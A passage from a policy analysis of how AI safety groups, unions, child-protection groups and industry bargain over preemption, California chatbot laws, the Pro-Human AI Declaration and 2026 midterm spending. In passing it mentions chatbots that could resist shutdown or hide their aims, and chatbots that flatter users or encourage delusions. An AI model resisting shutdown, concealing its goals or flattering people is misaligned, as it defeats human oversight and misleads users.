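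The dispute over data centres has not broken up the labour movement. The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026) reports that some unions want more projects and others want a moratorium, but that this has not caused major divisions so far. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that public hostility puts construction unions in a good position to demand safety, job protection and a share of profits from AI companies. That kind of package could keep several allies together. However, only about 11% of American construction workers belong to a union, so companies could try to replace those who refused to build, although specialised electricians may be hard to find.

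### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has taken money from AI companies. In July 2025 it announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, funded by $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million including $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy, based in New York, was to offer free training and reach 400,000 teachers within five years.

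Critics feared that the companies were funding the academy to get into classrooms, where teachers could turn children into future customers. They also doubted that a union could regulate companies that paid for its training. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, replied that teachers needed to understand AI and help decide how schools used it. She also cited other unions that had built training centres with industry. AI was entering schools anyway, and without the academy many teachers might have learned about it from the companies' own courses.

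The money did not stop the AFT from campaigning for limits on AI. Weingarten appeared with Sanders in April 2026, but later told reporters that the union wanted "protections and safeguards" and did not support the moratorium. The AFT's affiliate, the American Association of University Professors, did support it. That difference could suggest that the funding influenced the AFT, but Weingarten said the union was deferring to the AFL-CIO, whose leaders also opposed a moratorium. A more direct test of the funding's influence would be whether the AFT supports rules that would cost its funders money, such as strict limits on selling AI products to schools.

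### Would a slowdown help the members?

"Slowing AI" can mean building fewer data centres, limiting the training of more capable models, or restricting what employers do with existing ones. The table gives the likely effects of each on union members over the next few years. It leaves out any reduction in catastrophic risk, which would benefit them all. These are judgements, and the unions may see their interests differently.

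| Members | Fewer data centres | Limits on training | Limits on employers' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades | Lost work | Some lost work | Little effect |
| Nurses | Small benefit | Small benefit | Large benefit |
| Actors and writers | Small benefit | Some benefit | Large benefit |
| Drivers | Little effect | Little effect | Large benefit |
| Teachers | Little effect | Uncertain | Probable benefit |

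Most union members outside construction would gain more from rules on how AI is used at work than from either kind of pause. A studio can already copy a voice, and a hospital can use software to justify cutting staff. Stopping the next model would leave those systems in place. But better models may make many more jobs replaceable, and a limit on training would give unions time to negotiate before that happens.

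Building workers would lose work immediately under a moratorium, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. Data centres accounted for 2.3% of US construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law, though some trades and regions depend on them much more. Slower building might suit some local workers better than a boom. If a region's data centres need 10,000 worker-years of construction, finishing in two years takes 5,000 workers, many of whom will have to travel there and then find other jobs. Spreading the work over five years takes 2,000 workers, who can stay employed for longer. But a moratorium wouldn't provide that steady work, and developers may use the delay to build elsewhere.

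AI safety groups could therefore reduce the conflict by asking for limits on training and leaving the issue of data centre construction to other campaigns. Some conflict would remain, because companies build some of the largest data centres to train new models, and electricians would still want to know what work would replace those projects.

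## Can child-protection groups and AI safety groups be divided by separate deals?

Politicians in both American parties want to pass laws to protect children, so child-protection groups get better offers than most other potential allies of AI safety groups. Two series of events since 2025 have tested whether they would accept such an offer at their allies' expense. In Washington, the White House and some members of Congress offered protections for children along with preemption of state AI laws. In California, OpenAI and a leading children's group agreed on a ballot measure that would have been hard for legislators to change later.

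### A moratorium with an exemption for children

When federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails. Congress can also forbid state laws that don't conflict with federal law. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to publish a safety plan, while California requires both a plan and reports of serious incidents. If the federal law sets a floor, developers must do both. If it sets a ceiling, they only have to publish the plan. If Congress instead passes only a moratorium, it suspends the state law without replacing it, so developers have to do neither.

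AI companies argue that they cannot follow dozens of different laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and proposed a voluntary federal framework in their place. States had 741 AI bills pending at the time, according to Fortune (2025), but that number overstates the burden, since most bills never become law and many of these overlapped. In an August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety.

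In May 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws to a budget bill. This threatened AI safety groups, whose best chance of binding rules was in the states. It also threatened child-protection groups, because state laws on chatbots and recommendation systems regulate AI too. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), opposed the moratorium at first, but in late June she and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety.

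The exemption did not cover state laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety advocates rejected the exemption because a company accused of breaking a state chatbot law could argue that the law was such a burden, and the state might spend years in court before it could enforce the law. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Blackburn withdrew her support a day after making the deal. She said Congress should pass protections such as KOSA before it stopped states from passing their own. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

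The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, and a year later Senate leaders were again hoping to pass a preemption law. The vote was also an easy test of the alliance, because the exemption only promised to spare child-protection groups part of a loss, so they gave up very little by refusing it. But Blackburn had shown the White House, in her explanation, what a better offer might contain.

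### Exemptions by executive order

President Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order. The order could not repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. It also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but not state child-safety laws. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 likewise combined protections for children with a call to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

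Neither document gave state laws on catastrophic risk the same exemption. A child-protection group that trusted the exemption could therefore have stopped opposing preemption, while AI safety groups still had to fight it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that warns the public about advanced AI, opposed both the moratorium and the executive order.

Some campaigners tried to keep the two causes together by using harm to children as an argument against preemption in general. Demand Progress' *AI Companies Dismiss Safety Warnings in Pursuit of Profits* cites reports that Meta's chief executive had rejected parental controls for chatbots and that OpenAI had fired an executive who warned about a planned "adult mode". It presents these as reasons for Congress to let states regulate AI. This argument would be weaker if preemption came with a believable exemption for laws that protect children.

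### Different packages for different allies

In June 2026 two rival preemption packages were under discussion in Washington, and each offered something to a different group. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released theirs on 4 June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording seems aimed more at laws like California's SB 53, which covers safety protocols and incident reports, than at rules about how children use chatbots. AI safety groups would have exchanged state rules for federal ones, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says that a safety group criticised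 the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The White House was meanwhile negotiating with Blackburn. In return for preemption of some state AI laws, it would support the Senate version of KOSA, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorised digital replicas of people. Blackburn's spokesperson told Axios' *Scoop* that the package would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Blackburn had asked for similar terms in 2025.

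The White House offer was also a clear separate deal. Child-protection groups would get the duty of care they had wanted since 2022, and performers would get federal protection against digital copies. AI safety groups would get nothing and could lose state AI laws. Free-speech groups objected too, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026).

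White House officials discussed the plan with conservative organisations, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, and with RAINN, a nonpartisan group that works against sexual violence. The officials met separately with industry representatives, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Zweifel-Keegan's account of the meetings mentions no AI safety group. Meta, which endorsed KOSA that month, may have been willing to accept a duty of care in exchange for relief from state AI laws.

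Child-protection groups did not rush to accept a deal. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reports that advocacy groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and that White House officials disagreed about how far preemption should go. The value of state powers to these groups became clear that summer, when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle a lawsuit by California and 28 other states over features they said were addictive to children.

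Their hesitation makes sense on the simple arithmetic of separate deals. Suppose a group values KOSA at 80 points and its existing state laws at 50, and the deal would override a share *s* of those laws. If the group thinks KOSA has a chance *p* of passing without the deal, it gains by accepting when

80 − 50*s* > 80*p*.

If *p* is 30%, the group does better by accepting the deal even if it loses every state law. If *p* is 60%, it does better by refusing any deal that overrides more than 64% of them. Two groups with the same aims could therefore disagree because they estimate *p* differently. One might give more weight to the Senate passing KOSA by 91 votes to 3, and the other to the House never voting on it. Neither could calculate this properly in June, because nobody had settled how much state law the deal would override. An AI safety group that cares only about catastrophic risk loses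 from any deal that overrides the state laws addressing that risk.

The deal then stalled. The House passed its children's package without the duty of care, after Democrats won changes that let states pass stricter laws. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session on AI planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

By September he was working on a third package with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would override state AI laws.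 The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

| Proposal | What it offered | State laws it would override | Who might accept it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised moratorium, June 2025 | A conditional exemption for child-safety laws | Most other AI laws, for five years | Child-protection groups that trusted the exemption |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Federal duties on catastrophic risk | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | AI safety groups that thought the duties strong enough |
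| White House and Blackburn, June 2026 | KOSA, age verification, protection from digital replicas | Some AI laws, extent undecided | Child-protection groups and performers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care on catastrophic risk and a power to block models | AI laws, extent unpublished | AI safety groups |

The September draft put AI safety groups in the position that child-protection groups had been in three months earlier. No state has given them anything as strong as a power to stop an unsafe release. But if getting that power meant losing California's chatbot laws, they would be accepting a separate deal that hurt groups that had helped them defeat the moratorium. Refusing the deal out of loyalty would be harder to justify if they believed that the bill could prevent a catastrophe that would also kill children.

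None of these proposals had become law by 7 December, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and would take control in January. They might write a federal standard of their own, but Smith did not expect the election to end the differences between state laws.

Preemption has not yet divided the two communities, but this is weak evidence of solidarity, because no child-protection group has had to choose between a finished bill containing KOSA and preserving its allies' state laws. In 2025 the two communities only had to oppose the moratorium. In 2026 the people making the offers could not agree on terms. The House and Senate wanted different versions of KOSA, and the White House had not decided what to ask for in return.

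### California's chatbot bills and rival ballot measures

California's legislature passed two bills on children and companion chatbots in 2025. SB 243 requires companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, to remind children that they are talking to a machine, and to take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. AB 1064 would have gone further by forbidding companies to offer children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, among other things. Common Sense Media, a large children's group that reviews media and campaigns on technology, sponsored AB 1064. Nearly 70 organisations supported the bill by late September, according to the group's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

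On 13 October Newsom signed the weaker bill, SB 243, and vetoed the stronger one. According to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said industry pressure had reduced SB 243 to "basically a Nothing Burger". TechNet, an industry trade group, later gave his complaint some support when it wrote that legislators had removed independent audits from the bill "following industry engagement".

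Newsom objected that AB 1064 could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. His worry was reasonable, because no developer could prove that a general-purpose chatbot would never encourage a teenager to do something dangerous. Supporters could have answered that companies should not sell such a product to children until they can control it. Many AI safety advocates say something similar about more powerful systems.

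Steyer, of Common Sense Media, then filed a California ballot measure to restore what the veto had removed, and OpenAI responded with a competing one. Anyone in California who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot. If voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so a company can weaken a strict measure by paying for a milder one and campaigning harder for it.

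On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), its main requirements are age checks, parental controls, annual risk assessments, independent audits, and limits on advertising and simulated romance. The state attorney general would enforce them. Steyer said Common Sense Media had written the measure and did not want to "confuse voters with competing measures". That day he also described the deal as strategic, saying he would use any political tool that could get most of what he wanted for children.

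Common Sense Media's reasoning resembles group B's in the example with ten measures. It had just lost AB 1064 to a veto and faced an expensive campaign against OpenAI, which pledged $10 million to the joint measure. A fairly certain gain could look better than a small chance of a larger one. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* points out that OpenAI had opposed AB 1064. Its support for audits and risk assessments was therefore a real concession.

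The groups that had campaigned beside Common Sense Media criticised its deal with OpenAI. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which sponsors state technology laws. He complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had worked together on AB 1064. His organisation and Tech Oversight California told lawmakers that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", which it defined to exclude mental or emotional distress caused by chatbots. They also said it would exempt AI companies from some protections in existing Californian law.

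Bennett also worried that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had approved it. If chatbots became dangerous in some new way, a third of the members of either chamber could block a response. Like the preemption packages, the deal gave child-protection groups a law now and made it harder to pass a better one later.

In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a coalition letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026) objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had contrasted OpenAI's first ballot proposal with SB 1047 and SB 53, California's two bills on advanced AI, which went through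 the legislature, where companies and critics could argue over the text.

### The coalition whose members did not know who paid

OpenAI also paid for a coalition to promote the measure. The day before the merger became public, three of OpenAI's lawyers formed a political committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to a summary of a San Francisco Standard investigation on the blog of Mysterium VPN, a software company. The coalition's homepage and list of members did not mention OpenAI. In February, emails asking child-safety groups for support described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense".

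The Standard found that OpenAI had provided all the coalition's money, and that several supporters did not know this. One nonprofit leader quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* described "a very grimy feeling". At least two groups left after learning about the funding, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. A television report posted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* did name OpenAI, but described it as "joining forces with" a group that its own lawyers had founded.

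By March the coalition was asking groups to endorse a list of policy priorities that the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Almost any children's charity could support such a list, and their combined names would make a company's position look like the view of a movement. This is a more direct attempt at capture than anything companies did at the UN summits on sustainability, where the business council openly put its name on its statements. But vague wording was not enough to keep every group in the coalition, and those that left did so because of who had written the list, even though they had no objection to its wording.

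Common Sense Media's role is harder to judge. It had a history of fighting OpenAI, and the measure's critics also wanted many of its provisions. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads a company that sells age verification and would profit from the measure. As with the bootleggers who liked Sunday closing laws, a profit motive alone is weak evidence against a rule that child-protection groups had asked for anyway.

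### From the ballot to the legislature

Common Sense Media met with its critics in February, and the group and OpenAI put their ballot measure on hold. The debate moved to SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, says the bills built on the ballot measure's framework. The bills also changed that framework in ways that answered some of the objections.

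| | Ballot measure | SB 1119, as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | Outside the definition of "severe harms", according to critics | Covered if severe and reasonably foreseeable |
| Lawsuits by families | Limited, according to EPIC | Allowed for children who suffer actual harm, including punitive damages |
| Independent audits | Yes, with results reported to the attorney general | Yes, every year, under rules written by the attorney general |
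| Changing the law later | Two-thirds vote of the legislature | Ordinary legislation |

Common Sense Media supported the bill, and so did Encode, the AI safety group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode had special reason to distrust OpenAI. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused the company of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while Encode was working on SB 53. Encode and Children Now, a state advocacy group, still wanted a stronger bill. So did CFT, the Californian affiliate of the American Federation of Teachers, even though the national union had funding from OpenAI. CFT asked legislators to ban chatbots that simulate friendship or affection with children.

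OpenAI also came to support the bill. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI (2026) praised the bill's audits and risk assessments and stressed that it preserved teenagers' access to AI, including "responsible uses of memory" from earlier conversations. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies may be liable if they fail to act.

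The law regulates teenagers' use of chatbots without the near-ban that Newsom had seen in AB 1064, and avoiding such a ban seems to have been what OpenAI cared about most. But OpenAI also accepted lawsuits and audits that the industry had resisted a year earlier. If it was trying to capture the child-protection movement, it mostly failed.

It is unclear how much Common Sense Media's deal contributed. It gave legislators a detailed text to start from, and because OpenAI had agreed to audits in January, opposing them in August would have been awkward. But Newsom had already promised in his veto message to work on a new bill, and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths were putting pressure on everyone. The critics also deserve some credit, because if all of them had joined the January deal, Californians might have voted on the measure with its narrower definition of harm. The split among child-protection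 groups probably improved the law, and it was brief, since most of the groups involved ended up supporting the same bill.

### Do children's laws help with severe risk?

Someone worried about extinction could regard all this as a distraction. A chatbot that passes every test in SB 1119 might still help a terrorist make a weapon, or resist its developer's attempts to shut it down. In the case of Cruz's cancelled session, children's legislation did take time from catastrophic risk, but the delay was short. He returned to the subject in September with a stronger proposal than Congress had seen before.

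California provides better evidence because it passed laws on both subjects at about the same time in 2025 and again in 2026. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, on AI safety, two weeks before SB 243, on child protection. In 2026 he signed laws on the independent evaluation of AI models' safety risks and on a public registry of AI auditors the day before he signed the children's bills (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). Anthropic supported the evaluation laws. OpenAI had asked the federal government in 2025 to override state laws, but by August 2026 it was asking California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

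Harm to children can also lead officials to ask for things that AI safety groups want. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter users, encourage delusions or groom children. Their demands included independent audits, outside testing before release, public records of incidents, procedures for recalling dangerous products, and protection for employees who raise concerns. Few of these are specific to children. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 suggested aligning the bill's audit rules with two other bills on AI auditing, so one auditing profession might eventually serve both child protection and AI safety.

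The overlap is limited because tests for severe risk need different skills. A state could pay auditors to check how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers without ever paying anyone to test models for hidden goals.

Nothing in California's record suggests that protecting children used up the state's willingness to regulate severe risk. But two years in one Democratic state are weak evidence, and Newsom might have signed SB 53 anyway. Congress is different because it has less time for technology bills and can override state laws. KOSA alone would leave SB 53 in force. Combining KOSA with the preemption that the White House wanted in June could have overridden SB 53 without replacing it with another rule on severe risk.

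## Should AI safety groups build a broad alliance, a narrow one, or one for each issue?

AI safety groups alone probably could not defeat a federal deal that traded SB 53 for KOSA. More allies would improve their chances, but allies have demands of their own. Some advocates want a broad alliance under a single name. Others prefer a narrow one, limited to severe risk and the few partners who share that concern, or a new one for each measure.

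### Ninety people in New Orleans

In early January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them without telling them who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. The group had come to ratify a text that came out of a series of workshops.

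The institute published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March. Its 33 principles fall under five themes, which *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility and accountability of AI companies. Some principles are quite specific, such as that AI systems should never become legal persons and that executives should face criminal charges for certain egregious harms.

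The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, and AI safety groups such as Encode and ControlAI. Steve Bannon signed, as did Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute at first counted the AFL-CIO as a signatory, but the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, had signed instead. The difference matters because the AFL-CIO also has to satisfy building unions that want more data centres. The full list of organisations includes a travel guide and several duplicates, so its length is a poor measure of support.

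Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, helped draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that the teachers could push for child safety on their own, but that legislators would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some political opponents joined them. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute kept hearing participants say that their other disagreements would have to wait until they had got AI right.

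Nobody from the AI industry was invited. In 2017 the institute had produced an earlier set of AI principles with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other technology leaders. Javorsky called the industry's absence this time "a very deliberate design choice", because companies' size and money had tended to make their views dominate similar events. The history of the UN sustainability summits suggests this worry was justified. But excluding companies from the event removes only one route to capture, since the AFT's training academy already had money from three of them.

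Even the least popular position won approval from 94% of those present. That is high for such a mixed group, but Tegmark had chosen the guests, and most were already fed up with technology companies. They were also voting on principles, which impose no burden on anyone until they become law.

The polling has a similar limitation. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, 80% preferred a future in which AI serves people, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for harm. Another 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. The 80% included 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Donald Trump voters. But someone who cared only about children, or only about monopolies,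 could choose the first statement for that reason alone, and the statement mentioned no costs, such as slower medical research. The poll is therefore good evidence that the package is popular, but only weak evidence that voters agree on what should be in it.

### Could the signatories agree on a law?

The table lists four of the principles, as the poll worded them, and what a legislator would have to decide about each. The last column is a judgement based on the signatories' interests and past positions.

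| Principle | Support | What a law would have to settle | Likely dispute among signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should identify itself as artificial | 78% | Which systems, and how often | Little |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 77% | A ban or design rules, and how to check ages | Privacy advocates against age checks |
| Society should prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits | 69% | Whether to break up companies, tax them or make them share models | Left against right, and safety groups against open release |
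| No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe | 69% | What superintelligence is, who judges the consensus, who enforces the ban | How much power to give a regulator |

Nearly all the signatories could support a labelling law now. California already requires companion chatbots to remind children they are talking to a machine. But a label does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

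A law on children's emotional attachment to chatbots is also achievable. Encode and the AFT's Californian affiliate lobbied for stricter rules on children's chatbots in 2026. The American Conservative finds that right-wing critics of AI, though sometimes vague about policy, especially on labour, tend to favour limits on minors' access to chatbots. Age checks are the most likely cause of disagreement. Meredith Whittaker, who signed the declaration and runs the encrypted messaging service Signal, would have reason to object if every adult had to prove their age.

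The principle on monopolies hides a much deeper disagreement. Progressive Democrats may want to break up the largest companies, while a conservative family group may only want to stop them from writing their own rules. Some campaigners against concentrated power want developers to be required to publish their models' weights, which many AI safety researchers consider dangerous. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on people's control over technology, said when it signed that the provisions on competition and liability would "need elaboration".

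Of the four, a ban on superintelligence matters most to AI safety groups and would be the hardest to write. To enforce it, an agency would need the power to inspect data centres and stop training runs. Bannon and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, could both want the ban and still distrust whoever ran that agency. "Broad scientific consensus" would also be hard to define. If the law required 90% of experts to agree that superintelligence was safe, a small minority could block it for decades, but some signatories would think a 60% threshold reckless.

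### From the declaration to the midterms

The alliance's next big event was the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute planned for 15 September. The speakers were to include Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026). Also on the programme were Senator Marsha Blackburn, who three months earlier had been negotiating with the White House to trade preemption for KOSA, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Garcia told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of KOSA. The word "pro-human" was broad enough to include people who disagreed about that trade.

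The Future of Life Institute also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. The declaration mostly calls for limits on companies, but the coalition also wants to design "a Pro-Human AI stack", meaning its own architecture for AI systems, and to create demand for better products. The steering committee's members are the Future of Life Institute, the research institute Mila, Project Liberty, Omidyar and Ergo Impact. No union, church or parents' group has a seat, although such groups gave the declaration much of its political weight. If the coalition starts promoting particular systems as pro-human, these five organisations will have a large say in what the term means.

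Other campaigners used threats. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, said it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat whom the AI industry had backed (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Guardrails Alliance draws support from AI workers and two teachers' unions, including the AFT, according to Gage. The AFT therefore agreed with Bannon on principles while supporting a committee that campaigned mainly against Republicans.

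| Network | Main supporters | Record in the November election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they targeted lost |

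The groups that wanted stronger rules outspent the industry's side, although Leading the Future alone had raised more than $140 million (Curi). Gage puts total spending at $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from AI safety and populist committees. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 seats.

Much of that money went into one congressional primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million against and for Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Encode's Nathan Calvin argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the industry's attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand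 votes of winning. That may be partly true, but by Stan's figures Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him.

The populists' widely quoted score of 11 out of 11 is less impressive than it looks. It counts one Republican senator, Jon Husted, twice, because both committees opposed him. All but one of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

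Local ballot measures are better evidence because they put one question directly to voters. The industry lost 40 of 41 votes on data centres across ten states. But these voters were deciding on construction near their homes, not on dangerous models, and many building workers would have sided with the industry.

The losses among Public First's Republicans are worrying for a broad alliance. The network had backed both parties so that the issue would not become identified with either one, and it now has few new Republican allies in Congress. Leicht explains in *AI & Jobs* that more may be hard to find because Republicans need to keep technology investors and populists in the same party, while Democrats can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to those investors. An alliance that began with Bannon and Sanders may become a Democratic cause even if nobody intends it.

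### Is "pro-human" clearer than "safety"?

"Pro-human" does imply something that "safety" does not, which is that AI should not replace people at work, in friendship or in government. The declaration also gives allies a text to consult, whereas "AI safety" never had one that all its users accepted. Some people would reject the declaration. For example, a researcher who thinks that future AI systems may deserve moral consideration could object to permanently ruling out legal personhood for AI.

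But few companies will call themselves anti-human. In November 2025 Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to develop "humanist superintelligence", though many people who signed the declaration four months later want no superintelligence. A company selling an AI tutor could say the tutor frees teachers for the human part of their work. The AFT might agree, while a parents' group might think the tutor is replacing a teacher.

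The word "pro-human" also unites people largely because they share an opponent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley's race to replace people. Laclau's theory would predict that such a bond holds as long as the companies refuse every group's demands. Teachers' unions have since reached an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training, which is a small gain for schools and doesn't threaten their allies. But a company that conceded more to some groups could weaken the alliance without disputing what "pro-human" means.

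"Guardrails", the other popular word of 2026, is at least as vague. Weingarten and the two campaign groups use it, and so do the building trades working with OpenAI. Leading the Future told Axios that it wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". "Pro-human" therefore makes it somewhat clearer than rival terms do what its users oppose, but it is no more useful for drafting a law.

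### The case for staying narrow

Supporters of a narrow alliance think AI safety groups should use their limited time on a problem few others will work on. Thousands of organisations can campaign on jobs, children or electricity prices, but very few can write a good test for whether a model is hiding its aims. A safety group that joins a broad alliance has to attend its meetings, answer for its other demands and perhaps accept a law on children or labelling as a joint victory. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint when he asked for a separate name for preventing extinction.

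A broad alliance also makes more enemies. A senator who might support testing models for biological weapons may refuse to help a group that also opposes data centres in the senator's state. Dean Ball warned in 2024 that an alliance with unions would make AI safety look simply anti-AI. The midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal law on severe risk still needs Republican support.

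There is some evidence that narrow efforts work. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, covers little besides severe risk, and Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047. Most lobbying coalitions in American states have ten members or fewer, which suggests that small ones can be useful.

However, a small group of experts has few votes to offer. Researchers worried about extinction probably could not have produced the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium in 2025 by themselves. Research on lobbying also suggests that diverse coalitions do better on issues as crowded as AI now is.

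A group that cannot deliver votes tends to need money, and much of the money in AI safety comes from the AI industry. Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the main safety network, received $40 million from Anthropic. According to Sledge, Anthropic does not allow its gifts to be spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network. Even if Anthropic sincerely wants strict rules, a narrow alliance that depends on one developer would struggle to campaign for a measure that hurt that developer more than its rivals. The broad alliance needs such donors less because its churches and unions have their own members.

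A narrow alliance would also have disagreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. Advocates who agree that extinction is the main danger can still want opposite things from Anthropic.

### One measure at a time

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They suggested that researchers concerned with near-term harm and those concerned with long-term harm choose particular projects that serve both concerns. One of their examples was protecting public debate and informed decisions from the effects of AI. Researchers concerned with near-term harm might want this to protect the next election, while those concerned with the long term might want it because a society that cannot tell truth from fabrication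 will be bad at governing powerful AI.

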